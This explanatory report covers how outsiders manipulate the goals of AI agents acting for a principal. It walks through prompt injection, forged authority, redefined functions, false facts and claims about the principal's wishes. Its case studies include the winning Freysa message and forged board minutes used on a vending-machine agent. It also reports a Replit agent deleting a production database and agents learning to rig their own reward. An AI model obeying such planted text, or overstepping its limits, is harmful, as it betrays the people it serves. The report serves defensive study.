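# Manipulating the Goals of AI Agents That Act for Someone Else

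## What does it mean to manipulate an agent's goal?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions, such as searching the web, reading and sending email, filling in forms, running code and paying bills. Most agents today are built around a large language model, with software that passes the model's output to tools and returns the results to the model. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), an agent differs from a plain chatbot in the steps between producing text and finishing a task. It gathers what it needs, acts, checks the result and adjusts, rather than answering in one pass.

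An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose wishes it is supposed to carry out. If a traveller tells an agent to book a hotel near a conference for under 200 euros a night, the traveller is the principal. The hotels, the booking site, reviewers and anyone who can comment on a page the agent opens are outsiders. These outsiders, most of whom mean no harm, can put text in front of the agent but have no right to set its goal.

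The traveller's sentence is only part of what determines the goal. Standing rules may also apply, such as an employer's travel policy or a developer's requirement that the agent ask before paying. The traveller also has wishes that nobody wrote down, such as getting the room for the nights of the conference, in a hotel that exists, and not having a card number passed to strangers. The term "goal specification" covers the instructions, the rules and what the agent infers about the principal's wishes. The vaguer the request, the more the agent has to infer, and the more opportunity there is for interference. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns users against very broad orders, such as going through all their email and doing whatever is needed, because breadth makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model.

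Goal manipulation is an outsider's attempt to change what the agent believes its principal's goal is, or what it believes that goal requires. This definition includes cases where, in a narrow sense, only the agent's beliefs change and its goal stays the same. For example, if a false listing puts a distant hotel next door to the venue, the agent is still looking for a nearby hotel. The wider definition is more useful because the traveller ends up just as far from the conference whether the agent's goal or only its beliefs were changed. Also, some goals are defined by what a particular person wants, so a false belief about that person is already a change of goal.

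### Orders and material in one stream

Before each step, the software around the model assembles a text from the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the traveller's request, and whatever the agent has read so far, such as search results, hotel pages and replies from the booking site. The model uses all of this text to work out its next step. NIST, the US standards institute, describes current agents as generally combining trusted instructions and task data "into a unified input". It traces what it calls agent hijacking to this lack of separation, an old kind of flaw in computer security. Developers do label the parts, and OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. Labels and training affect how much weight the model gives a passage, but the passage still reaches the model through the same channel as the instructions.

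Shahriar and colleagues break an agent's work into a loop of eight stages. In the first, perception, the agent uses the request and the system prompt to form an understanding of the task, which in the hotel example is a room in a particular district, on particular dates, for at most 199 euros. It may then retrieve stored information, reason, plan, choose an action and execute it. Next it observes the result, and outsiders can influence it here because the result is a page that a hotel wrote. The agent may then reflect on its work before repeating the loop. In a simple agent, the initial understanding of the task isn't fixed, because the model rereads the request on every round, now alongside the hotel's page.

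Publishing a page is the easiest way for an attacker to reach the agent, but the survey lists others. An attacker may write to the agent's memory, control a tool it uses, or send it messages through a channel meant for other agents. In the hotel case, the manipulation could come through a note the agent saved on an earlier trip, a search function the booking site runs, or a sales agent working for the hotel.

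Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and concluded that all attacks in the group aimed at tool use have one underlying cause, "principal trust inversion", in which the agent gives outside material the trust that belongs to its principal. Chu classified the papers without a second reader to check, so this conclusion rests on one person's judgement. It fits NIST's account of the cause.

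### Five routes to the goal

An outsider who wants the traveller's agent to book the wrong hotel can attack the goal specification through authority, instruction, meaning, facts or wishes. This five-way division is this report's own. Among published taxonomies, Chu sorts attacks by the layer of the system and the time over which an attack unfolds, and Shahriar and colleagues sort them by entry point and stage of the loop. Those taxonomies help an engineer decide where to put a control, while sorting by what the outsider alters helps identify what the agent would have to know to notice that something was wrong.

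Authority concerns who may give the agent orders. A message arrives through the booking site's inbox, signed with the name of the traveller's employer, and raises the limit to 400 euros. The order is plausible, since employers do raise limits, but the employer didn't send it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, classifies this kind of attack as identity spoofing. Its *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* puts impersonating a user and impersonating another agent under the same heading.

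An outsider can also add to the traveller's request without trying to change whose instructions rank highest. A hotel's page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, instructing any AI agent to book the most expensive suite. The attacker doesn't have to pretend that the line came from anyone in particular. The attack works if the agent adds the instruction to its tasks. This is the simplest case of prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material the agent reads so that it treats them as if they came from its principal. Security writers call the injection indirect when it arrives in a web page, an email or a file, and direct when the attacker types it into the conversation.

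*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an office example modelled on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker emails an organisation and hides an instruction in the message. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, the agent's task changes from summarising it to collecting earlier messages and attachments and sending them out of the organisation. The employee clicks on nothing, and the agent uses only the employee's own permissions.

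The third route is to change what the words, rules or tools mean. Suppose the booking site defines "near the conference" as anywhere inside the ring road, or describes a non-refundable purchase as a free hold. The traveller's words are the same, but they now refer to something else. Sotiropoulos also describes a case in which a tool accepts a loose command to clear out old items, and an attacker supplies input that leads the agent to count valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then sends a summary and the affected data to an outside address. Each step stays within the agent's permissions.

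The facts determine what the agent's goal requires in the circumstances. A false notice that the conference has moved across town gives the agent a good reason to book across town. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until the agent stores in memory that chartered flights are free and makes bookings that skip the payment check. A pricing rule could also be classed under meaning, since the two categories overlap. An attacker may not need outright falsehoods. SecurityWeek describes search results that keep praising one supplier and raising doubts about its competitors, which makes an agent more likely to recommend that supplier. Conventional security tools that look for known signatures may find nothing malicious to flag.

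The remaining target is the agent's beliefs about what its principal wants. A page written for agents might argue that people who set a round-number limit mean it as a rough guide, and that a traveller with a talk to give in the morning would rather pay 260 euros for a quiet room. This might be true, and a good human assistant sometimes goes ten euros over budget for such reasons. An agent that refused to learn anything about its principal from outside sources would be harder to manipulate in this way, but worse at its job.

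Real attacks combine these routes. The forged message from the employer uses false authority to deliver an instruction, and a false fact can make a strange reading of the traveller's wishes look sensible. The routes are ordered from instruction to wishes because the outsider's text looks progressively less like a command and more like the information an agent needs. A filter that searches for commands might catch the line about the suite, but it would find none in the notice about the moved conference, which reads the same as a genuine notice from the organisers.

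### Three things it is confused with

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its safety rules for its own user. If the traveller coaxes the agent into forging a hotel receipt for an expenses claim, the traveller gets what they asked for, but the agent breaks the developer's rules. In goal manipulation, the principal loses out. The techniques overlap, and for some time the terms did too. According to SC Media, OWASP closely linked prompt injection to jailbreaking in 2023, and by 2025 it had broadened its account and distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect injection. SC Media reports that OWASP's definition still includes any user prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways. OpenAI defines prompt injection more narrowly, as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model.

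OpenAI's version is closer to what matters here, but it needs correcting because the person typing is not always the principal. When a shop sets up an agent to sell its goods, the shop is the principal and the customer is an outsider. The customers who talked vending-machine agents into giving away stock, and the players who tried to argue an agent called Freysa out of its prize money, were manipulating the agents' goals, even though they used the ordinary chat window.

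An agent can also get its task wrong without outside interference. It may read 200 euros as the price of the whole stay, or find a hotel near a venue of the same name in another city. OWASP has a separate entry for agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input". Sotiropoulos cites an agent on the coding platform Replit that invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. The distinction is less clear than the entry's wording suggests, since OWASP's longer description of the same threat also mentions attackers who exploit prompt injection. A wrong booking also looks the same to the traveller whatever caused it. The distinction still matters because nobody is trying to make accidents more frequent, whereas an outsider can try different wordings until one works and then use it on every agent that visits the page.

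Agents can also manipulate people. OWASP's list of agent risks includes one version of this, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", in which users approve something harmful because an agent presents it with confidence. Both kinds of manipulation can occur together. In Sotiropoulos's example of a supplier payment, an outsider plants a false entry in an assistant's memory, so the assistant reports that the payment meets policy. The report misleads the finance employee whose job is to check the assistant, and the employee approves a fraud.

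### Where the terms come from

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, when people were finding that they could make applications built on the language model GPT-3 ignore their instructions. Two months later, *Ignore Previous Prompt*, by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro, divided such attacks by aim into "prompt leaking", which gets an application to reveal its hidden instructions, and "goal hijacking", which replaces a prompt's original goal with printing a phrase the attacker has chosen. The goals were small enough to fit in a single prompt, and the damage was a line of unwanted text.

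The idea became much broader when applied to agents. OWASP's threat catalogue includes "Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation", in which attackers exploit the lack of separation between data and instructions to alter an agent's planning, reasoning and self-evaluation. OWASP describes this as an extension of prompt injection, because an injected objective can distort an agent's reasoning over the long term. In one scenario, the attacker adds small sub-goals one at a time, and the plan drifts from its purpose while the reasoning still looks logical. The entry is also broader than goal manipulation as defined above, because it includes trapping an agent in endless self-analysis, which paralyses it without giving it a new goal.

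In December 2025 OWASP published a ranked list of risks for agents. The first entry is "Agent Goal Hijack" (ASI01), which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates with EchoLeak. In the release-candidate definition, which Sotiropoulos reproduces, attackers "manipulate an agent's natural-language input to affect and alter its intended goals", resulting in stolen data, manipulated outputs or hijacked workflows. Drafts called the risk "Agent Behavior Hijack", and OWASP (2025) still used "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in its press release for the launch. The word "goal" refers to what an agent is trying to do, while "behavior" would cover anything it does.

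The scope of the category depends on whose wording is used. LatticeFlow AI, a company that assesses AI systems against the list, paraphrases the category broadly as interference with an agent's objectives, choice of tasks or decisions. It includes forged messages between agents and poisoned data among the means. But OWASP also has separate entries for forged messages and poisoned memory, and it puts the deletion of valid records as "old" under tool misuse. Counting only the incidents filed under ASI01 would therefore miss some of the attacks that work through authority, meaning or facts.

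## Why can what an agent reads change its goal?

A planted command can work because the agent receives orders and material in one stream of text. An argument about what travellers really want could still redirect an agent that never takes orders from a web page, depending on how the agent got its goal. A designer can write the whole goal down in advance, or can name a person and leave the agent to find out what that person wants.

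### Goals an agent would guard

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function defines an agent's goal completely by giving every outcome a number for how desirable it is. The agent predicts the results of its possible actions and scores them with its current function. Letting someone replace that function usually scores badly, because the agent would then pursue something else. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that adopts the goal of burning books at an arsonist's suggestion. An agent that foresaw this change would reject the suggestion.

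The argument applies only to an agent that foresees the consequences of a change and judges them by its present utility function. Omohundro also allowed three exceptions, though he thought the first two unlikely in practice. A utility function might refer to its own stored value, it might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile, or the agent might benefit from visibly adopting a desire for revenge, since the threat deters attackers.

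Others can still deceive an agent whose goal function is protected. If the fixed goal is to find the cheapest room within 500 metres of a given map reference, a hotel can lie about its price. But no message about the traveller can change what counts as success, because the goal doesn't mention the traveller.

Hardly anyone can write such a goal correctly. In a standard textbook example, a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. If that robot also protected its utility function from change, it would resist its owner's correction as firmly as a suggestion from someone malicious.

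A goal can be defined by reference to another person, as in "Do what Paul wants." The wording can stay the same for years while what it requires changes with Paul and with what the agent learns about him. An agent might guard that wording as firmly as Omohundro's agent guards its utility function, but an outsider could still change what the agent tries to do by manipulating its evidence about Paul.

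### Assistance games, and where a forgery gets in

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard mathematical model of such an agent, the assistance game, which is played by a human and a robot. The starting state of the world and a quantity θ, which describes what the human values, are drawn at random. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. On each turn, both observe the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, which depends on θ, so the robot does well only by giving the human what the human values. The robot treats each human action as evidence about θ and updates its distribution.

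Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two players can do as well as possible using only the current state and the robot's belief about θ, without the rest of the history. This makes the model tractable, but it also means that anyone who can change that belief can change what the robot does.

In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies, and θ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the human puts on paperclips rather than staples. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human makes two staples, the robot infers a low θ, acts as though it were one sixth, and makes 90 staples. The paper doesn't include an outsider, but one could tamper with the robot's view so that it sees two paperclips instead. The robot would then make 90 paperclips, and if θ really is one sixth, the human would get a reward of 15 instead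 of 75. The robot would have reasoned correctly, and its aim of serving the human would not have changed.

In the game, the robot sees the human's actions directly. The traveller's agent sees emails, web pages and saved notes, some of which only appear to come from the traveller. The most obvious way for an outsider to manipulate the agent is to forge a message. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's update depends on the whole policy it attributes to the human, because that policy determines how likely each action would be under each possible θ. An outsider can therefore also leave the traveller's real message alone and supply a false account of how to read it, such as the page claiming that people who set round-number limits mean them loosely.

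Even the people an agent legitimately serves may have reason to mislead it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that serves several people with different preferences, each of whom might exaggerate to influence what it does. They explored whether people are less tempted to exaggerate when they have to show their preferences through their own choices, since someone who pretends to like a bad option then has to live with it. This deterrent doesn't apply to an outsider who writes a web page, because the outsider doesn't have to live with the result.

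### Learning a goal while pursuing it

The assistance game assumes that θ is fixed before play begins. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that is still learning its goal while acting on what it has learned so far. In their framework, a learning process is a rule that takes a complete history of the agent's actions and observations and returns probabilities over reward functions. Because the agent's own actions are part of that history, the agent may be able to influence what it learns.

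A reward-learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on which world the agent is in. The agent's actions can then reveal that function but can't change it. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h). The probability of reward function R after history h is the average of its probabilities in each possible world μ, weighted by how likely that world is given h. A process is unriggable if no choice of policy changes the reward function the agent will end up with on average. This is a weaker condition, since every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds, in expectation, if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

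Their running example is a child choosing between banking, with a reward of 10, and medicine, with a reward of 1, who decides by asking one parent. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one uncovers a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child instead knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, and the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, asking one parent is no better on average than asking the other, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because the choice of parent determines the career whenever the two would give different answers.

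Riggable processes lead to odd behaviour. If the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career follows, the child still asks her, for a score of 9 rather than 1. Yet the penalty makes asking her the worse choice by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small simulated grid. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to avoid them. By staying undecided, it could collect the banker's money and credit itself with half the reward. It counted this as 4.9 points, but the doctor's standard would have given it −0.1.

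Unriggability isn't enough either. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a chess agent plays white or black. The agent is rewarded for winning, but before the toss it can press a button to be rewarded for losing instead. Whether or not it presses the button, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still presses the button because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

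In all these cases the agent does the manipulating. *REALab* (2020) describes the general worry that an assistant's actions can influence any feedback mechanism from which it learns its objective. The results about incentives apply only loosely to a language-model agent booking a hotel, because it doesn't calculate the value of its own learning process. But its goal still depends on the history, and outsiders write part of that history. If the agent treats the first confident statement about the traveller's budget as final, an outsider who makes that statement sets the budget.

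Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to explain their proposed repair. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change its goal, but one told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour can write the message itself. They propose specifying the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

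The envelope example also shows two ways an outsider could attack. In the first, the outsider forges a report of what a sealed envelope says. This gives the agent a false belief, which opening the envelope would correct. In the second, the outsider changes the message before the agreed hour. Because the agent was told to follow whatever the message says at that hour, this changes the goal itself, and further checking will find no mistake. Sealing the envelope early prevents the second attack but not the first.

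Fixing the agent's goal in advance also stops the principal from changing it later. A traveller who learns on the train that a colleague is coming too wants the agent to take that into account. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if humans can modify a learning process while it runs, "it will almost certainly be riggable", so the safe designs require people to decide a great deal in advance.

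### Working on the principal instead

In 2019, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an attack he called "persuasion as fragility". If an AI system serves whatever a person wants, an attacker can leave the system alone and change what the person wants. Christiano was examining the assumption that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one. Persuasion is one possible exception. An attacker can't change the goal of an AI with a fixed aim, such as making paperclips, by persuading a person, but AI systems that serve people depend on those people's minds staying sound.

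Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised two related problems that he thought other approaches to safety were leaving out. In the first, the AI does harm by accident. Machine-learning systems often behave badly on inputs unlike those they learned from, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. An AI that sincerely tried to help by searching for what a person would like most would in effect be searching for the inputs on which that person's judgement fails. It might offer people options they can't resist, such as stronger versions of video-game addiction, or change their circumstances so fast that their values give essentially random answers. If asked for moral advice, it might produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

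Dai's second problem is deliberate corruption. In a world where many AI systems serve different owners, each owner has an incentive to use theirs to shift other people's values. Dai expected attack to be easier than defence, because an attacker can check whether the target's values have changed, while a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information. A person could cut off all outside contact, but that would severely limit their own moral development. People who think their values are simple can protect themselves with less sacrifice by telling their AI to block anything that might change their minds, but people who are unsure what is right can't do that without giving up on finding out.

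One researcher disputed the comparison with machine learning because humans have explicit reasoning, which can notice that a case is strange and distrust a quick reaction to it. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but doubted the check would hold against strong optimisation, and suggested that human persuaders already get past it in cults and conspiracy theories. Both sides were arguing from analogy. Another commenter raised the more basic objection that a person's values can hardly be out of line with themselves, so if Paul wants something new after a conversation, that may just be what Paul now wants.

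Stuart Armstrong's essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* suggests that people often have no single real view on an issue. In a 1950 survey he cites, only 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States, and 66% then said the same of American journalists in the Soviet Union. When the interviewers reversed the order of the questions, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which figure is the true one, because although some respondents had firm convictions about press freedom or national security, most had weak versions of both, and the first question brought one of them to mind.

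He concludes that if chance facts decide what people come to value, a capable agent can manipulate their values by manipulating those facts. But without some such process to fill the gaps in people's values, an agent trying to serve them wouldn't know what to do. He adds that people are most changeable on matters they have thought about least. Many details of an errand are like that. The traveller may have no view on a quiet room until the question comes up, and how it comes up may decide the answer. The agent would then have no existing preference to check against if it wanted to know whether an outsider had misled it about the traveller's wishes.

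### What a literal agent gives up

One response is to make the agent follow the instruction literally and infer nothing more about the person. Such an agent would be hard to manipulate, but it would also ignore preferences the person hadn't stated. For example, it would book a bed in a shared dormitory because that is near the conference and costs less than 200 euros.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that tries to infer the person's underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows literal orders. They also analysed how performance degrades when the robot has a wrong model of what the person cares about or of how rational the person is. An outsider who tries to distort an agent's view of what the traveller wants is trying to give it such a wrong model. Milli and colleagues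 suggest that robots should decide when to obey but lean towards obedience.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) supports a similar caution about reading too much into behaviour. A "literal" robot learns from what people do by assuming that they are acting on their preferences. A "pedagogic" robot assumes that people choose their actions to teach it, so it draws stronger conclusions. The pedagogic robot did worse with a person who wasn't teaching than the literal robot did with a person who was. In the empirical results, the literal robot was the better choice with either kind of person. The people in the experiments were honest, so the results don't measure resistance to forged evidence, but such evidence should do more harm to an agent that draws stronger conclusions from it.

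In one experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational a robot assumed a human to be. The robot performed best when it assumed a level of rationality between the two extremes. When it assumed the human acted randomly, it learned nothing from watching them, and when it assumed the human acted perfectly, it couldn't tell many different preferences apart.

### Do clearer instructions remove the problem?

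A principal can ease the trade-off by writing a more complete request. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted user requests by how much they leave open. Some specify both the action and its details, such as booking a particular hotel for particular dates. Others specify the action but leave the details to outside content, such as booking whichever hotel the organiser's email recommends. The loosest requests specify no action and tell the agent to follow the instructions in the email. Attacks succeeded far more often on these than on the other two kinds.

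*On Task, Off Track* (2026) defines correct behaviour with a rule that helps explain why an agent's goal can change with what it reads. Outside content may inform a task and guide how the agent does it, but instructions in that content can't authorise a departure from what the user asked for. If the user asked the agent to do whatever an email says, an instruction planted in the email hardly departs from the request. Ma and colleagues note that people tend to give agents looser requests, because much of the point of using an agent is to hand over the details.

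A precise but incomplete instruction can protect an agent less well than a general one. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compared instructions for models that screen email for phishing. On one class of phishing, a general-purpose prompt caught 26.3 percentage points more of the emails than a prompt centred on whether the sender's domain matched the links. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that follows instructions closely, relied on the match so heavily that it caught only 30.1% of that class. Models with stronger built-in safety behaviour did better, partly because they didn't follow the narrow rule. When the instructions were complete, though, the models that followed instructions closely were easier to control precisely. Following instructions closely is therefore an advantage only if the principal has foreseen what the outsider will do.

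The agent could also ask about whatever the principal left out. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 728 task-attack combinations. They removed one necessary detail from each request, such as a date or a recipient, so that the agent had to ask for it, and then put the attacker's instruction in the reply. For comparison, they gave the agent the complete request and put the same instruction in ordinary tool output. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, was higher when the agent had to ask, rising from 1.8% to 34.0% for OpenAI's o3 and from 11.1% to 63.1% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Most of the increase came from putting the instruction in the reply, which the agent trusted more because it had asked for the answer and expected it to matter.

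The attack requires an outsider to get text into the reply. A principal who answers through a channel that nobody else can write to would be much safer, provided they don't paste in an outsider's text. Filtering the replies helped only a little. A filter adapted by Sehwag and colleagues lowered the rate for Google's Gemini-3-Flash from 35.7% to 27.0%.

An agent reads a request alongside everything else, however clear the request is. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that prompt injection is an architectural problem that a better system prompt won't remove. A clear request can also leave out facts the agent needs. An agent told to book the hotel nearest the conference hall, and to infer nothing else, still has to learn from somebody where the hall is.

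## How have people talked agents out of their goals?

In November 2024, the developers of Freysa, an agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency, gave it an almost unambiguous instruction not to send the money, then invited the public to talk it into disobeying. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), Freysa was told that if it decided to send the money it would "fail regardless of anything that is said", and that this rule could never change. A year later, journalists at the Wall Street Journal tried to talk an agent that ran their office vending machine out of its goals. Both groups were outsiders who knew they were playing a game.

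### Freysa and the money that was supposed to be coming in

Players paid for every message they sent to Freysa, starting at $10. The price rose by 0.78% with each message but never reached its $4,500 cap. Each failed attempt made the prize bigger because 70% of the fee went into it. By the end, 195 players had made 482 attempts, a message cost about $450, and the prize was $47,316.

The first 481 attempts failed. Some players claimed authority by posing as security auditors, and others made philosophical or emotional appeals. One appealed to the real wishes of Freysa's makers, saying that approving the transfer would serve the agent's "ultimate objective" of building trust. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* recounts that Freysa told one of these players the proposal ran into the "impenetrable wall" of its core directive. These players were asking the agent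 to set aside its rule, which the rule's wording forbade.

The winner, a player known as p0pular.eth, did not challenge the rule. In *0xfreysa/agent*, Willison (2024) describes what he thinks was the winning conversation, which he found by digging through the game's website. The final message claimed authority by announcing that the session had ended and a new one had started in an administrator's terminal. It then instructed Freysa to reply only with a function call, so that the agent would neither explain itself nor refuse.

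The player then correctly repeated that Freysa had to protect the pot, but redefined the agent's two functions, claiming that the one for approving transfers was for money coming in and the one for rejecting them was for money going out. Finally, the player falsely offered to contribute $100. Freysa called the approval function, but its software hadn't changed, so it paid the player the whole pot.

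Under the new definitions, Freysa could give the money away and still follow its rule. The message used four of the five routes at once, so we can't tell from its success which ones were necessary. But players had already tried false authority and failed, which suggests that the message worked largely because of the redefinition.

The winner also had an advantage that many attackers lack. Willison points out that the developers had published the system prompt and source code, so anyone could read the exact rule and write a message to fit it.

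One success in 482 attempts isn't a very useful success rate, because the attempts varied so much in quality and the first success ended the game. The fees made blind guessing a bad bet. At the final price, a player with a one in 482 chance would have paid about $450 for an expected return of about $98. But the fees were no obstacle to someone with a good idea, and an attacker who plants text on a web page doesn't pay them.

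The developers ran the game again with a fee cap of $20, and a player won $12,920 in what The Block calls a similar way. For a third round they hid the system prompt at first and revealed it over seven days. The task was to get Freysa to say "I love you" in a conversation of five messages. A player succeeded and collected $20,843.

### A vending machine gives away its stock

The Wall Street Journal's agent had a more ordinary job, managing a vending machine in the newsroom. The three-week trial began in mid-November 2025. The agent, Claudius, was a customised version of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model. Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by having them run businesses, built the hardware and software. Joanna Stern, the reporter who stocked the machine, described the trial in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

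Claudius started with $1,000 and was told to make a profit by stocking popular products. It chose what to buy, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat app. While only a handful of people could message it, it said it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions", and it turned down requests for cigarettes and underwear. Then the newsroom opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists, and its resistance weakened as they negotiated with it.

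Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, standing in the basement of Moscow State University. She relied mainly on false facts, describing a situation in which the agent had no reason to make a profit. Claudius eventually announced a two-hour "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" during which everything would be free. It still gave a business reason for the giveaway, presenting it as research into market behaviour.

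Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a Journal rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The rule was made up to give his demand false authority. Claudius set every price to zero, although free snacks would not have fixed a breach of confidentiality even if the rule had been real.

Around the same time, staff talked Claudius into buying the PlayStation for "marketing purposes", which made a gift to the newsroom look like a business expense. The agent also bought a live fish and some bottles of wine, gave everything away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. In this first version, Stern had to approve each purchase, and she was there to see what would happen. The purchases are therefore weak evidence of what would have happened at a company whose reviewer was trying to protect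 its money. The prices are better evidence, since Claudius set those itself.

### The forged board meeting

After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs brought in a second version of Claudius, which ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could place orders of up to $80 by itself. They also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and keep Claudius in line. Seymour stopped the free promotion, and for a while Claudius turned down price cuts and special requests.

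Long came back with two forged documents. One was a charter that described the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees. It misled the agents about the wishes they were meant to serve, since a business with that mission might sensibly give snacks away. The other document was the minutes of a board meeting that never took place. The minutes named people from the Slack channel as board members and recorded decisions to suspend Seymour's power of approval and temporarily halt all for-profit sales. Like Barry's rule, they used false authority to deliver an instruction.

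Claudius correctly told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated, and called them a "fraud attempt to usurp your authority as CEO". Seymour's first response was also sound. It told Claudius to accept no orders based on the minutes, and to demand that Long get one of four named colleagues to confirm that the meeting had happened. But the two agents kept discussing the matter until Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything in the machine was free again.

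This is the most informative episode in either case, because the agents reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Claudius had already detected the forged document, so a better forgery detector wouldn't have helped. The agents failed to turn their suspicion into a lasting refusal. The Wall Street Journal doesn't report what changed Seymour's mind, or whether any of the four colleagues replied.

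Their replies might not have helped either. Two of the four were called Joanna and Rob, presumably Stern and the man who had invented the compliance rule. If Seymour took the names from the minutes, the forger had chosen the people who would vouch for them. Checking a claim of authority requires a source that the person making the claim doesn't control.

### The same supervisor at Anthropic

The supervisor was first used in Anthropic's offices, where the company had been running Claudius for months. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, explained why in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview. Claudius tended to say yes when people asked for something free, so Andon added a second agent and strongly prompted it to put profit first.

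The results were mixed. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour arrived and that the number of items given away halved. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which reduce revenue just as discounts do. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite having Seymour as chief executive.

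These figures make it less likely that the newsroom coup was a fluke, because they cover many everyday decisions rather than one elaborate prank. They don't show how many of the approvals were mistakes, since some customers will have deserved their refunds and a good human manager would also have approved some of the requests.

Axel Backlund, Andon's other co-founder, described in the same interview how Seymour's supervision of Claudius weakened. Seymour would start by protecting the profit margins. Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount. Seymour would agree to an exception, and after more discussion the two would come to share the same view. A customer who persuaded Claudius therefore also had Claudius arguing their case to Seymour.

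Anthropic let Claudius hold a vote on what to name the new chief executive, later called Seymour. One employee told Claudius that everyone in their part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job.

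Petersson remembers the vote as even more chaotic. He says another employee claimed that Tim Cook, the head of Apple, had confirmed that every Apple employee backed a certain name, and Claudius credited it with 164,000 votes. The eventual winner then persuaded Claudius that the vote had been about who should be chief executive all along. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take control back, while Petersson says the human chief executive resigned the next day. In both accounts, false claims about the votes came first, and then the meaning of the vote changed. This gave someone who had started as an outsider the authority to give the agent orders.

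Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes incidents from seven machines at AI and AI-adjacent companies, with more than 500 users in total. In one deployment, a customer had asked the agent to include a trust score and a business score in every message, and the agent seemed to prioritize the scores far above profit. During a promotion, it sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him use the credit to pay the $1,000. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for a dollar. The attack looked like a harmless formatting request, but it worked through the meaning of the scores, which changed what the agent treated as success.

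The agent cancelled its promotional orders after someone asked whether the promotion made financial sense. Andon Labs found more generally that a reminder of the profit goal could get an agent to pursue it again, and that well-meaning customers sometimes gave one. These reminders worked because of the same openness that let people talk the agents out of their goal.

### Explanations for giving way

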